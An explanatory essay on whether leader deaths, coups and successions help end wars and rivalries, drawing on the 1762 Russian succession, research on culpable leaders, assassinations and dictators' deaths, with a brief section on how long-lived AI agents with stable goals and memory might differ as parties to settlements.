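# Leader deaths, turnover and fading grudges in settlements between rivals, and what changes with long-lived AI agents

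## How changes of ruler bear on settlements between rivals

Leader turnover is the replacement of the person who effectively rules a state, whether by death, election, term limit, coup or foreign removal. A settlement is a written or tacit arrangement by which rivals stop fighting over something they both want. Historians and political scientists ask whether a new ruler finds it easier to end an inherited war, and whether a peace lasts after the people who made it are gone. The same questions arise for AI agents, which might one day be parties to settlements and which need not die, change their aims or forget.

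### The Russian succession of 1762

Empress Elizabeth of Russia died on 5 January 1762. Russia was then fighting Prussia alongside Austria in the Seven Years' War. Its armies held East Prussia and had entered Berlin in 1760. On the day she died, her nephew and heir, Peter III, sent an envoy to tell Frederick II of Prussia he wanted peace. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in March and signed a treaty in St Petersburg on 5 May. Austria fought on without its strongest ally until February 1763, when it made a peace that left the pre-war borders almost unchanged.

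Frederick had expected to make concessions. The Presidential Library's *Russia and Prussia concluded the Treaty of Saint Petersburg* recounts that he told his envoy, Baron Goltz, to give up East Prussia if the Russians insisted. Peter invited Frederick to draft the treaty, and Frederick's draft conceded nothing. Some of Peter's officials tried to get better terms. Mansourov, who surveyed the Russian scholarship in 2026, describes how the emperor's aide Dmitry Volkov prepared a version more favourable to Russia, but Goltz rewrote it, read the result to Peter over a private dinner and won his approval. Russia returned all the territory it had taken.

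Most historians think only Elizabeth's death and Peter's accession saved Prussia from destruction, according to Schweizer and Leonard (1983) in *Britain, Prussia, Russia and the Galitzin Letter*. Szabo (2008), in a history of the war on the continent, titles the chapter that ends in January 1762 "The Defeat of Prussia". But Schweizer and Leonard also cite evidence that Russia was tiring of the war well before Elizabeth died. Her chancellor, Mikhail Vorontsov, argued for peace at a meeting with her in November 1760. A diplomat reporting to Copenhagen in autumn 1761 wrote that war taxes were causing loud complaints. Peter said that the war had cost thirty million rubles and that the army would need ten years to recover.

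On 9 July 1762, six months after Peter's accession, his wife overthrew him and took the throne as Catherine II. She had no attachment to Frederick and dropped the alliance Peter had just concluded with him, but she kept the peace because, according to the Presidential Library, Russia needed a respite. That suggests exhaustion would have pushed any Russian ruler towards some settlement, while Peter's accession decided when it came and how little Prussia gave up. The evidence is limited, though, because Catherine inherited a treaty that had already signed away Russia's conquests. Staying out of the war was therefore easier for her than leaving it would have been for Elizabeth, who had heard Vorontsov's advice and fought on for another fourteen months.

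Historians also dispute Peter's motives. Contemporaries attributed his policy to hero-worship of Frederick. Plenty of testimony supports this, though a good deal of it comes from Catherine and her friends, who had a coup to justify. Other historians whom Mansourov discusses see a strategy, because Peter was also Duke of Holstein, wanted to recover the neighbouring duchy of Schleswig from Denmark, and needed Prussia on his side. His accession, which ended one war, therefore nearly started another. On 1 July his government told Denmark, which had been friendly with Russia for more than a century, to surrender the territory or fight. At least one Russian historian, Sergey Dolya, thinks Peter was bluffing. Eight days after the ultimatum, Catherine seized power in a coup and withdrew the orders.

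### Four events that the claim runs together

Cases like this one suggest that some conflicts lapse, and some settlements last, because other people replace those who quarrelled. This claim covers four different events, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

The narrowest kind of change is a ruler's death in office. Researchers value natural deaths because a war seldom affects their timing. If policy changes right after one, a turn in the fighting is less likely to have caused both the change of ruler and the change of policy. But the choice of successor is rarely accidental. Elizabeth of Russia had made Peter her heir, and he had openly criticised the Seven Years' War for years before he inherited it.

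Another category covers any change of ruler, whatever the cause, including Catherine's coup, lost elections and expired terms. These changes are much more common than deaths but harder to interpret, because a badly run war can itself lead to a ruler's removal. When a government falls during a war and its successor makes peace, the change of ruler may have produced the peace, or public weariness with the war may have produced both.

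Replacing a generation takes decades and involves soldiers, officials and voters as well as rulers. The hope is that people who did not live through an injury will care less about it, but grievances can be inherited. Denmark took Schleswig in 1720, eight years before Peter III was born. He took over the grievance from his father, and in 1762 he threatened war to recover the territory.

Finally, a grudge can fade while the same leaders remain in power, but a settlement alone doesn't show that this has happened. Maria Theresa of Austria and Frederick both kept their thrones throughout the Seven Years' War and then made peace. Both states were worn out, so they could have made peace without either ruler forgiving the other.

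### Why rivals fight when they could bargain

To see how these events could matter, it helps to ask why states go to war at all when a peaceful division can leave both better off. Suppose two states both want a province worth 100. If they fight, the stronger has a 60% chance of taking all of it, and each side loses 10 whatever the outcome. War is therefore worth 50 on average to the stronger state (60 minus 10) and 30 to the weaker (40 minus 10). Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war, because they share the 20 that fighting would destroy.

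Rivals may fight rather than settle because they disagree about who is likely to win or how much each will lose, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Another reason is the commitment problem, in which a party cannot convince others that it will keep a bargain once doing so no longer benefits it. A state that expects to be much stronger in ten years can promise not to use its new strength, but no court will enforce that promise, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

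Whether keeping a bargain pays depends in part on patience, which economists express as a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next year's payoff counts against this year's. Say the weaker state receives 40 a year under a settlement. By a surprise attack it could get 80 for one year, after which fighting resumes and it gets 30 a year. Writing δ for the discount factor, it does better to keep the settlement if

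40/(1 − δ) ≥ 80 + 30δ/(1 − δ),

which works out as δ ≥ 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the bargain is worth 400 and breaking it 350. At 0.7 the figures are about 133 and 150, and the same state attacks. Neither the province nor the balance of forces has changed between the two cases. The only difference is how much the future counts with whoever is deciding.

Discount factors literally belong to rulers rather than states, and rulers answer to a supporting coalition, the people whose backing keeps them in office. Turnover can therefore affect a settlement in several ways. The new ruler may be more or less patient, or the rival may not yet know how resolved the new ruler is. A promise that rested on the old ruler's word may no longer be credible. The new ruler may also simply want something else, which best describes what happened in 1762. Frederick of Prussia was ready to give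 up a province to get Russia out of the war, but Peter, Russia's new ruler, gave him peace for nothing. Neither fresh news about the balance of forces nor a new Prussian guarantee explains the difference.

Peter handed back conquests that Russian soldiers had died for, put the army into Prussian-style uniforms and, on 7 July, ordered the Imperial Guard to leave the capital for the Danish frontier. Two days later, guardsmen helped Catherine depose him. A new ruler can change a state's policy faster than the people who keep him in power will accept, and the changes that survive may be the ones they can tolerate.

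### How often rulers change, and how they go

Natural deaths like Elizabeth's are a small part of modern turnover. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a dataset of the leaders of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. It lists whoever held power in practice, even if someone else held the title. Rafael Trujillo, for example, gave up the presidency of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942 but kept running the country, so the dataset still lists him as its leader for those years. Each of the 3,025 entries is one period in power, and one person can have several.

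| How the spell ended | Number | Share of all spells |
|---|---|---|
| Regular exit (retirement, term limit, election defeat and the like) | 1,955 | 64.6% |
| Irregular removal (coup, revolt, assassination and the like) | 577 | 19.1% |
| Natural death | 184 | 6.1% |
| Leader still in office when the data end | 169 | 5.6% |
| Removal by another state | 72 | 2.4% |
| Retirement through ill health | 60 | 2.0% |
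| Suicide or unknown | 8 | 0.3% |

Of the spells in office that had ended, 6.4% ended in natural death, or 8.7% counting suicides and retirements through ill health. Some of the irregular removals were killings, so the share that ended in a death of any kind is higher than 6.4%. Still, most rulers who leave office do so alive and by the rules. An argument that rests on mortality in particular therefore applies to a small minority of cases, at least since 1875. It applied more widely in the Europe of 1762, where hereditary monarchs commonly reigned until they died.

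The median spell lasted 729 days, or about two years. The mean was about 1,523 days, or just over four years, because some spells were very long. One in twenty lasted more than sixteen years, and one in twenty lasted less than three weeks. (Peter III's 186 days would fall well below the median.) Based on these figures, the longest-serving 5% account for at least 19% of all the time that rulers spent in power. A government that opens talks on a random day is therefore more likely to face one of these entrenched rulers than their share of spells suggests. They also have the most years in which to die in office, so death may end a larger share of long personal rivalries than of spells in general. This is a guess, because the published totals do not divide exits by length of tenure.

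Counting changes of ruler can also overstate how much changes. When François Duvalier of Haiti passed power to his son, the country got a new leader but, as Goemans and colleagues remark, hardly a new regime. To identify changes in an autocracy's ruling coalition, they therefore look for irregular exits followed by irregular entries. The ruler's identity can still matter. In their data on repeated crises, an earlier settlement seems to restrain the challenger who was party to it but not a successor. They planned to extend the dataset, so a later edition may give somewhat different totals.

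### Long life, stable goals and complete memory

All human rulers die, change their minds and forget, so it is hard to tell which of these helps end a conflict. An AI party to a settlement could do one without the others. A long-lived agent continues indefinitely as the same party. Goal stability means keeping the same aims over time and through updates or copying. Complete memory is an accurate, lasting record of every past dealing, which the agent can consult whenever it makes a decision.

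An agent could have long life, memory or goal stability without the other two. Suppose a company runs the same negotiating agent for thirty years but retrains it every few months, and its aims shift each time. The agent has long life, and perhaps a perfect archive, but not goal stability. Its partners would be roughly where Austria was in January 1762, when Russia had the same chancellor and the same treaties on file but different aims. Or suppose the company starts a fresh copy for each negotiation and deletes it afterwards. If every copy has the same aims but no access to earlier talks, the agent has goal stability without long life or memory. If each copy also receives the full transcript of its predecessors' dealings, the agent has complete memory even though each copy is short-lived, somewhat as a foreign ministry's files outlast its ministers.

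Long life, complete memory and stable goals differ in which human mechanism they would remove. Long life rules out a death in office, but an owner could still replace the agent or change its instructions, which would be another kind of turnover. Complete memory keeps the facts of an old injury available but does not determine how much weight the agent gives them. An agent with a flawless record might have aims that make an injury of forty years ago irrelevant. Stable goals could preserve a hostile aim even if the agent had lost all record of how the quarrel began, much as Peter III pursued a claim to a duchy lost before his birth. Only evidence can show how far real AI agents have any of these properties.

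## Why leaders who began a conflict find it hard to end it

Elizabeth of Russia and Peter III may have treated the war with Prussia so differently because they wanted different things. But political scientists have also proposed that a leader who takes a state into a war has more to lose personally from a bad ending than a successor does, which could explain such a difference even between rulers with the same aims.

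### Blame and the hope of a reversal

*The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco 2011) defines a culpable leader as one who is in power when a war begins, or who comes to power during it and has a political connection to a culpable predecessor. A vice-president who takes over when the president dies during a war would normally count as culpable, but an opposition leader who wins an election during the war would not.

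When a war goes badly, the leader who decided to fight is an obvious person for his supporting coalition to blame. He expects to lose his office, and perhaps his freedom or his life, unless he wins. Settling would bring that punishment immediately, so he has reason to keep fighting, which delays it and leaves some chance that a successful offensive or a collapse on the other side will save him. Most of the harm from the extra fighting falls on other people. Political scientists call continuing a war for these reasons "gambling for resurrection".

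A small calculation shows what drives the gamble. Suppose another year of war has a chance p of producing a win. A leader who ends the war without a win loses office with probability q, whether that happens this year or next. Write c for what the extra year costs the leader personally, as a share of what losing office would cost. Settling now carries an expected loss of q, and fighting on carries (1 − p)q + c. The leader does better to fight on if

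pq > c.

Cochran (2022), in *Will Putin's War in Ukraine Continue Without Him?*, quotes Croco as putting the probability of punishment close to one for a leader closely linked to the start of a failed war, and most likely at zero for a leader who merely inherited it. Take p = 0.1 and c = 0.03. With q at 0.95, pq is 0.095 and the leader fights on, although nine times out of ten the extra year will gain nothing. With q at 0.05, pq is 0.005 and the leader settles. The country's losses count only so far as they raise c, so a leader can have good personal reasons to continue a war that almost everyone else would be better off without. (An AI agent that nobody could punish would have a q of zero, and so no reason of this kind to gamble.)

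The example assumes the punishment is equally severe whenever the war ends. If a compromise today means retirement and a rout next year means execution, stopping early looks much better. Leaders are most tempted to take the gamble when they expect the same treatment after a poor settlement as after a complete defeat.

### Wars between states

Croco's tests cover 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders, according to her slides *Understanding Leader Behavior*. If each state entered its war with one leader, about 105 of the 396 took over during the war. Some of those had ties to their predecessors and therefore also count as culpable, so non-culpable leaders make up at most about a quarter of the total.

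She found that culpable leaders were more likely than other leaders to reach a favourable outcome. This follows from the theory, in which a culpable leader holds out for terms he can present as a win, while a leader who isn't culpable can accept worse ones. Her controls include regime type, the enemy's war aims, the balance of forces and whether the state joined the war voluntarily.

The result could also have another explanation. Badly run wars can bring down governments, so non-culpable leaders may tend to inherit wars that are already going badly. They would then get worse outcomes even if they bargained as hard as culpable leaders. None of the controls she lists measures how the war was going when a successor took over, and the balance of forces is only a rough substitute.

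If culpable leaders gamble, their wars should also last longer. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues examined 84 interstate wars between 1849 and 2003 in *Solving the Decider's Dilemma* (2017), counting each state's part in a war separately. After two years, about 25% of wars under culpable leaders were still going, compared with about 15% under other leaders. But when they adjusted for political institutions, national capabilities, population and the number of states fighting, culpability no longer had a statistically detectable effect on when a war ended.

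They think this is because culpable leaders can sack the foreign minister, blame him for failing to negotiate something better, and then concede. In their main models, replacing the minister makes it much more likely that the war will end in defeat. However, this effect appears only after a statistical correction for the possibility that ministers lose their jobs because a war is ending. The correction relies partly on leaders' natural deaths to predict when ministers will change, but the main model includes only eight such deaths, and they are poor predictors.

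Scapegoating also does little to explain why culpability had no effect. Ministers lost office in only about one in twenty of the monthly records, and culpable leaders should still have been slower than others to concede in the remaining months. A likelier reason is that Quiroz Flores and colleagues count only the leader who began the war as culpable. Croco also counts successors with political ties to that leader. Putting those successors in the non-culpable group would make a difference between the two groups harder to detect.

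The theory also depends on leaders suffering when they lose. Quiroz Flores and colleagues assume that they do, and have not tested whether leaders with a scapegoat suffer less. Croco's tests found that domestic audiences punish culpable leaders who lose but spare non-culpable ones. In *Peace at What Price?* (2015), Croco extends the argument with case studies and contends that researchers should look at the individual leader's link to the war instead of sorting leaders by regime type.

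Croco and Weeks argue in *War outcomes and leader tenure* that leaders are punished for losing a war only if an audience holds them culpable and institutions make them removable. Autocracies differ greatly in how secure their rulers are. Croco and Weeks find that war outcomes affect the tenure of leaders who meet both conditions. Saddam Hussein seized Kuwait in 1990, lost it within seven months and ruled Iraq for another twelve years. He was culpable, but nobody inside the country was able to remove him. A ruler that secure has less need to gamble on further fighting, so culpability should prolong wars mainly where leaders are in real danger of losing office.

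### Civil wars

Rebel leaders don't face elections, but they can lose the leadership of their movement, their freedom or their lives. Prorok (2013), in *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, collected data on government and rebel leaders in a random sample of the world's civil wars between 1980 and 2010. Her definition of responsibility resembles Croco's but also includes family ties to the first leader. *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes*, Prorok's summary of a later article, reports that responsible leaders were between 65% and 96% more likely than others to be punished for performing poorly in the war. They were 69% less likely to make concessions and 315% more likely (just over four times as likely) to end the war with a major victory or total defeat.

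The extreme outcomes are the most telling of these results because they help distinguish gambling from military strength. If responsible leaders merely had stronger armies, they should win more often and suffer fewer total defeats. Leaders who were gambling should have more victories and more total defeats. But the 315% figure combines victories and defeats, so it doesn't show how much each rose.

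Prorok traces the mechanism in Angola, where Jonas Savimbi led the rebel movement UNITA. Three attempts at a settlement failed under him: talks at Gbadolite in 1989, the Bicesse Accords of 1991 and the Lusaka Protocol of 1994. She argues that the risk of being punished, by others in UNITA as well as by the government, did much to undermine them. Government troops killed Savimbi in February 2002, and his successors signed a memorandum that ended the war in April. The effect of changing leaders is hard to separate from UNITA's military decline, even though the movement and its enemy were the same as before. UNITA's chances of winning had already dwindled by the time he died, and an army that can track down and kill the rebel leader is probably close to winning anyway. Military defeat may have already made peace nearly inevitable, with Savimbi as the last obstacle.

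Prorok concludes that while responsible leaders are in charge, mediators may make no progress unless they address those leaders' personal safety as well as the political dispute. Otherwise, the best time for mediation is when someone else takes over. In Colombia, for example, the government and the FARC guerrillas opened talks in 2012, shortly after leaders she classes as non-responsible had come to power. One of them was President Juan Manuel Santos. He counts as non-responsible, even though he had previously been the defence minister in charge of fighting FARC, because he had no tie to the people who were in power when the war began nearly fifty years before.

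Other research on civil wars is harder to reconcile with the idea that a clean break helps. Ryckman and Braithwaite (2020), in *Changing horses in midstream*, found that new government leaders can make negotiations and settlements more likely, but only if they come from inside the existing regime. They attribute this to the commitment problem. Rebels who lay down their weapons must trust the government not to turn on them afterwards, and an outsider who has just taken power is harder to predict. Yet an insider is likely to have a political connection with the leader who began the war, and so, on Croco's definition, should struggle to settle.

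*Leadership Change and Negotiation Initiatives in Intractable Civil Conflicts* (Lieberfeld, 2016) includes two insiders who did settle. Lieberfeld compares South Africa, Mozambique, Israel and the Palestinians, Northern Ireland, and Aceh in Indonesia. In each case, the government refused to recognise its opponents for at least ten years, then reached an agreement with them. He attributes the change mainly to new leaders on the government side. The rebels, who wanted recognition, usually made the first overtures and did not need a new leader to accept talks.

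In South Africa, P. W. Botha and his successor F. W. de Klerk belonged to the same governing party and faced much the same pressures. The Soviet Union began to withdraw from southern Africa in the mid-1980s, while Botha was in office, but he went on treating the African National Congress (ANC) as an instrument of communism. De Klerk met the ANC's conditions for talks in February 1990. By then the security forces had put down the uprisings of the 1980s, so he could present negotiation as a choice made from strength, which made it harder for his opponents to call it a surrender.

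Mozambique fits the theory less well. Samora Machel, who had offered the RENAMO rebels only an amnesty, died in a plane crash in October 1986. His successor, Joaquim Chissano, had been foreign minister when the war began in 1977 and was as culpable as a successor can be, yet he negotiated, and the war ended in 1992. Lieberfeld credits Chissano's diplomatic experience and looser attachment to Marxism, but also records a drought, an economy near collapse and the loss of outside patrons on both sides.

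Lieberfeld chose only conflicts that ended in agreement, so his cases can't show how often a new leader opens talks. They do suggest that a political connection is too crude a measure of who will be blamed. It groups Botha with de Klerk, and Machel with Chissano, even though the differences in how they behaved were what mattered.

A new leader may harden a rebel group's position for a while. New rebel leaders often lack the standing and organisation that a new head of government inherits, and may need to look tough to hold the group together or compete with rival factions. Some also profit from the war through diamonds or other resources. In 57 African civil wars between 1975 and 2007, rebel groups changed leader 39 times and governments 59 times. The parties signed 90 peace agreements, but only 11 came within eighteen months of a change on either side. Five of those followed a change of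 government leader within six months, and none followed a change of rebel leader that quickly.

The data cover roughly 322 years of war and between 32 and 90 agreements, depending on how one counts repeated agreements in the same year. If the agreements had fallen at random, two to five would have come in the six months after a change of rebel leader, and three to eight in the six months after a change of government leader. The five that followed government changes are therefore about what chance would produce, and the absence of any after rebel changes is suggestive at most. That absence is also hard to reconcile with Angola, where UNITA signed a memorandum within six weeks of Savimbi's death. The count presumably omits that memorandum or classifies it differently.

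### Leaders who inherit a war

Cochran looked more closely at the successors of culpable leaders, in a study of 85 leaders of states engaged in costly, protracted military interventions abroad. Of those who had begun the war, 86% kept fighting until they left office or achieved something that could reasonably be called a win. But 66% of those who inherited a war were also unwilling or unable to end it without victory. Some escalated while admitting in private that further fighting was pointless.

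Of the leaders who began a war, 14% ended it without a win, compared with 34% of those who inherited one. Successors were more than twice as likely to do so, which supports Croco. Cochran accepts that the difference may be statistically significant but stresses that most successors carry on with the war, so a change of leader often comes before peace but is rarely enough to produce it.

The 66% partly reflects how quickly governments turn over. A war can end only once, so a war that passes through many governments adds many leaders to the count who didn't end it. Leonid Brezhnev sent Soviet troops into Afghanistan, and of the three men who followed him during the war, only Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew them. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko fought on, but both were ill and each died within about fifteen months of taking office. France changed government at least nine times during its war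 in Indochina before Pierre Mendès-France accepted defeat in 1954, and a cabinet that lasts a few months has little time to end a war. The 86% may be too high as well, because a sample of protracted wars leaves out any that the leaders who began them quickly abandoned.

Cochran explains why successors continue a war by identifying at least four ways a leader can be blamed for its failure. Critics may call him a pretender, who took the country to war through poor judgement or for narrow interests, or a bungler, who gave the army too few resources or restricted how it could fight. They may call him a backstabber, who gave up a war the army could still have won, or a sellout, who accepted defeat but signed worse terms than he needed to and so betrayed the sacrifices already made. Only the leader who began the war can be called a pretender, but anyone who runs it can be called a bungler, and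 whoever ends it can be called a backstabber or a sellout.

For a successor, then, the probability of punishment may be well above the near-zero figure Croco suggests. In the earlier example, raising q from 0.05 to 0.4 raises pq to 0.04, which is more than the loss from another year of war, so the successor fights on too. Santos faced this danger in Colombia after he signed a peace agreement with FARC. Opponents campaigned against its terms as too generous to the rebels, and in October 2016 voters narrowly rejected it, so he had to renegotiate.

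Mendès-France and Gorbachev are standard examples of new leaders who ended wars they had inherited, but their circumstances were very different. Mendès-France took office in June 1954, a month after the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu surrendered, and had an agreement by late July. After such a public defeat, few people could plausibly claim that France was about to win. Gorbachev had no comparable single disaster to point to. He came to power in March 1985, and the last Soviet troops did not leave Afghanistan until February 1989. The contrast fits Cochran's view that blame matters most when the fighting has not decided the outcome, although two cases cannot establish it.

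### A successor who needs the same generals

The hardest test of the concept of culpability is a successor who opposed the war all along but has to work with the officers fighting it to end it. In October 2022, Cochran considered who might succeed Vladimir Putin during the war in Ukraine. His list ranged from Dmitry Medvedev, a hawk, to Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader, who was then in prison. Navalny would not have been culpable by any definition, so Croco's theory implies that he could have settled at little risk. But Cochran thought that even he would have faced serious danger at home.

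Soldiers carry special authority on whether a war is still worth fighting. If the generals say victory was within reach, the charge of backstabbing becomes much harder to answer. They may withhold their support even when they privately want to stop, because they expect the politicians to blame them for the defeat. During Russia's first war in Chechnya, from 1994 to 1996, General Alexander Lebed complained that politicians gave the orders and then ran off, leaving the army to take the blame. A new leader therefore has to convince the officers that he will not use them as scapegoats. This understanding is the bargain in the title of Cochran's book, *War Termination as a Civil-Military Bargain*. It depends on trust that a new leader has had no time to build. In Russia in 2022, the Kremlin and the defence ministry were already blaming each other for the army's retreats.

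*The civil-military politics of war termination*, a Stanford dissertation, offers evidence from data on international conflicts that wars are more likely to end short of victory when civilian leaders become more politically dominant. In survey experiments, senior American officers could also win public support for continuing a war, which made ending it politically harder for elected leaders. A successor's ability to end a war therefore depends heavily on how much control civilian leaders have over the military. Gorbachev was able to make several of his decisions about Afghanistan against the views of his military leaders because the Communist Party kept the army under firm political control.

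Peter III had no such protection. He returned conquests that his army still held, which exposed him to the charges of both backstabbing and selling out. His case also shows how the definition can mislead. Prorok's rule would count him as responsible because he was Elizabeth's nephew and chosen heir, yet many officers faulted him for ending the war.

The plotters had other grievances against Peter besides the peace, so the coup does not show that ending an inherited war is enough to bring down a leader. Catherine could then keep the treaty at less risk, because Peter had already taken the blame for its terms.

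## Whether the person, the coalition or the institutions must change

A failing war can bring down a government and also push its successor towards peace, so simple counts of how often wars end under new leaders can mislead.

Imagine 100 governments at war, 50 in wars that are going badly for them and 50 in wars that are evenly balanced. Governments fall in 20 of the bad wars and 5 of the balanced ones. Over the next year, 60% of the bad wars and 20% of the balanced ones end, whoever governs. Of the 25 wars with a new leader, 13 end, or 52%. Of the 75 wars without one, 27 end, or 36%. A researcher who compared these figures would conclude that new leaders bring peace, even though they have no effect in this example.

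Researchers who found that leader changes shorten wars had assumed that the changes were exogenous, meaning that they did not share causes with the end of the war. Quiroz Flores (2012), in *A Competing Risks Model of War Termination and Leader Change*, argues that researchers need to test this assumption. His method models the timing of leader changes and peace together, which allows for hidden influences on both, such as how badly the war is going in the example above. But the accuracy of the correction depends on the model's assumptions about those influences. Researchers can also look for leader changes that are closer to random.

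### Assassins who hit and assassins who miss

In November 1939, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near the spot where he had been speaking. Whether an attack kills its target often depends on details like this, which have nothing to do with the state of the country or its wars. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) use this luck to study what changes when a leader dies. They collected data on 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader.

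Assassination attempts are more common in troubled countries, so comparing countries that lost a leader with countries that had no attempt would repeat the mistake in the example. Jones and Olken instead compare successful attempts with failed ones. If luck decides which attempts succeed, the two groups of countries should be alike on average before the attack, and any later difference between them should come from the leader's death.

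In countries already fighting a small conflict, the violence was more likely to intensify after a successful assassination attempt on the leader than after a failed one. In large wars, a leader's death seemed to hasten the end, but the evidence for that is weaker. Perhaps a killing in a small conflict provokes reprisals or leads armed groups to fight over who takes power. A country already in a large war has less room to escalate, and the dead leader may have been the one prolonging the war in the hope of turning it around. These explanations are guesses, because comparing successful and failed attempts can show that a death mattered but not how.

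The comparison also measures the difference between an assassination and a failed attempt, not between an assassination and no attack. A ruler who survives may order a crackdown or attack whoever he blames, so part of the measured difference could be an effect of the failed attempts. Whether an attempt succeeds also depends on more than luck. Jones and Olken can adjust for guns killing more reliably than bombs, but a government that is falling apart may guard its leader badly, and that is much harder to measure. Only some of the 59 leaders killed were at war, so the findings on conflict rest on few deaths. An assassination also gives the leader's supporters someone to punish, so its effects may differ from those of a natural death.

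Killing an autocrat also made a transition to democracy about 13 percentage points more likely than a failed attempt did. Luck may have decided whether the ruler died, but his death could then change the country's institutions, so either the new ruler or the new institutions could explain why a conflict later eased or worsened. Jones and Olken give good evidence that one person's death can alter events, but their evidence does not separate the effect of replacing that person from the effects of other changes that follow the death.

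### When dictators die in office

Regimes usually survive when a leader dies naturally in office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, argue that most changes of leader give a regime's opponents an opening, but a death in office does not. They examined all 79 dictators who died naturally in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime remained intact through the following year, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. The figure was 43% after other exits, including coups, civil wars and foreign interventions.

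Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain the difference by who is left when the dictator dies. A dictator who keeps power until his death has kept the loyalty of most of his supporters. They still have their jobs, contracts and protection, and could lose them all by fighting over the succession, so they have strong reasons to agree on a replacement quickly, even without a named heir. Most autocrats avoid naming one for fear of creating a rival, the two researchers write in Good Authority. Dictators who died in office had ruled for an average of 16 years, compared with seven for those who left in other ways, so their supporters had had a long time to build up interests to defend.

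The gap between 87% and 43% makes death look more stabilising than it is. Revolutionaries who overthrow a dictator are often trying to destroy the regime too, so the leader's exit and the regime's collapse can be the same event. It would be better to compare deaths in office with years when the dictator neither died nor left. Death in office could raise the risk of collapse compared with those years, even though it is much less dangerous to the regime than a revolution. The finding therefore does not contradict Jones and Olken, who compare dead autocrats with surviving ones.

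About ten of the 79 regimes did not last the year. When Ahmed Sékou Touré of Guinea died in 1984, the army seized power before his party could choose a successor. It disbanded the party and the national assembly and abolished the constitution. Guinea had held regular elections under Touré, but its institutions depended on him more than their formal rules suggested.

These deaths offer a way to test what must change for a conflict to end. A natural death usually removes the ruler but leaves the ruler's coalition and institutions in place. If conflicts end soon after such deaths, the person probably mattered. If they continue under the successor, the coalition or the institutions may have been sustaining them. For example, Russia made peace with Prussia in 1762, after Empress Elizabeth died but while her chancellor was still in office, which suggests that Elizabeth herself mattered.

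### New rulers, new backers and new rules

A new ruler may want something different, as Peter did, or may judge the war more accurately. Ryckman and Braithwaite argue that leaders are slow to revise their beliefs during a war, and that a new leader can help a government correct them. On this view, replacing the leader can be enough, even if the successor belongs to the same party and keeps the same ministers.

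Lieberfeld offers some support. He searched two databases of civil wars and found no government that had reversed a long-standing refusal to recognise its opponents without first changing its leader. But he found no negotiated endings with such a reversal beyond the five conflicts he had already selected, so the pattern rests on those five. Each refusal had lasted at least ten years, and most countries change leader more than once in that time, so a change of leader would usually come before the reversal even if it had no effect.

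Quiroz Flores's results point towards the coalition, though not decisively. He compares large-coalition systems, in which leaders need the backing of many people (broadly, democracies), with small-coalition systems, in which they need only a few. He found that a change of leader never made a war more likely to end in large-coalition systems, and never made it less likely to end in small-coalition ones. Either effect could be zero, but overall he concludes that a change of autocrat is more likely to bring peace than a change of democratic leader.

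A change of coalition or a change of person could explain this result. A new president or prime minister has to satisfy much the same electorate as the last leader, whereas a new autocrat may bring in a different circle of officers, relatives or party bosses. But an autocrat is also freer to follow his own wishes, so the same result would appear if only the person mattered. Measuring the coalition's size cannot show which explanation is right, because its members can change while its size stays the same.

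Rooney (2018), in *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry*, measures changes in the coalition more directly. He argues that a rivalry harms some people more than others and benefits some. For example, an army may receive a larger budget because of the rivalry, while exporters lose a market. A leader who depends on the army then has reason to continue a rivalry that a leader who depends on exporters would prefer to end. Rooney uses data from the CHISOLS project, which record when a leader's source of support changes, and finds that rivalries become much more likely to end after such a change.

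Researchers had used regime changes as a proxy for changes in the ruling group. The two often don't coincide, because an opposition party can win an election and bring in new backers under the same constitution. Rooney separates them and finds that regime transitions also have a separate effect.

In *A certain gamble*, Saunders (2023) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that researchers have credited new leaders and coalitions with the effects of institutional change. He examines rivalries that ended between 1919 and 2010. Institutional reform in one state made its rivalry more likely to end, whatever the two sides were fighting about. Neither irregular changes of leader, such as coups, nor changes in the coalition had an effect.

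Saunders argues that when a new leader offers to drop a territorial claim, the rival cannot tell whether the offer is sincere or whether the next leader will revive the claim. Institutional reform changes what future leaders can do and is hard to undo, so it gives the rival better grounds to risk a concession. This is an answer to the commitment problem. If it is right, even a sincere new leader may fail to end a rivalry because nobody can be sure his policy will last.

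His finding that rivalries became more likely to end after any institutional reform fits this reasoning less well, because it includes reform towards autocracy, which often frees a ruler from the limits that would make his promises believable. Perhaps the new arrangements are still hard to reverse. But a government in upheaval may also be too weak or too busy to keep up a rivalry, which would produce the same pattern without making anyone's promises more credible. Again, something else may have caused both the reform and the end of the rivalry. Defeat in 1945 gave Japan a new constitution and ended its rivalry with the United States, so the constitution should not get credit for everything that followed from the defeat.

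Rooney and Saunders agree that institutions matter but disagree about whether a new coalition matters without institutional change. Revolutions often replace both the coalition and the institutions, so few cases can separate their effects. Small differences in how researchers define a new coalition, a reform or the end of a rivalry could therefore determine the result. Until someone tests both sets of definitions on the same list of rivalries, the evidence on whether a new coalition matters by itself will remain weaker than it appears in either article alone.

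Rivalries may also end for reasons outside both states. *Security, bargaining, and the end of interstate rivalry* argues that a rivalry ends when both leaders are willing to accept the same offer at the same time, and that a threat from elsewhere makes them more willing. Two enemies who both fear a third state could settle without a new leader, coalition or constitution on either side. *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* puts outside threats, the importance of the disputed issue, regime change and sudden political shocks into a single model of 63 long rivalries, which reduces the risk of crediting one explanation with the effects of another.

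Some of the disagreement may disappear if we distinguish wars from rivalries. Quiroz Flores asks when a war stops, whereas Rooney and Saunders ask when two states settle their main differences and stop threatening each other. A ruler can order a ceasefire within a week, and the enemy can check whether the shooting has stopped. Ending a rivalry requires each side to trust the other for years, including under future leaders. A change of leader could therefore be enough to end a war without ending the rivalry.

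### Stalin and the Korean armistice

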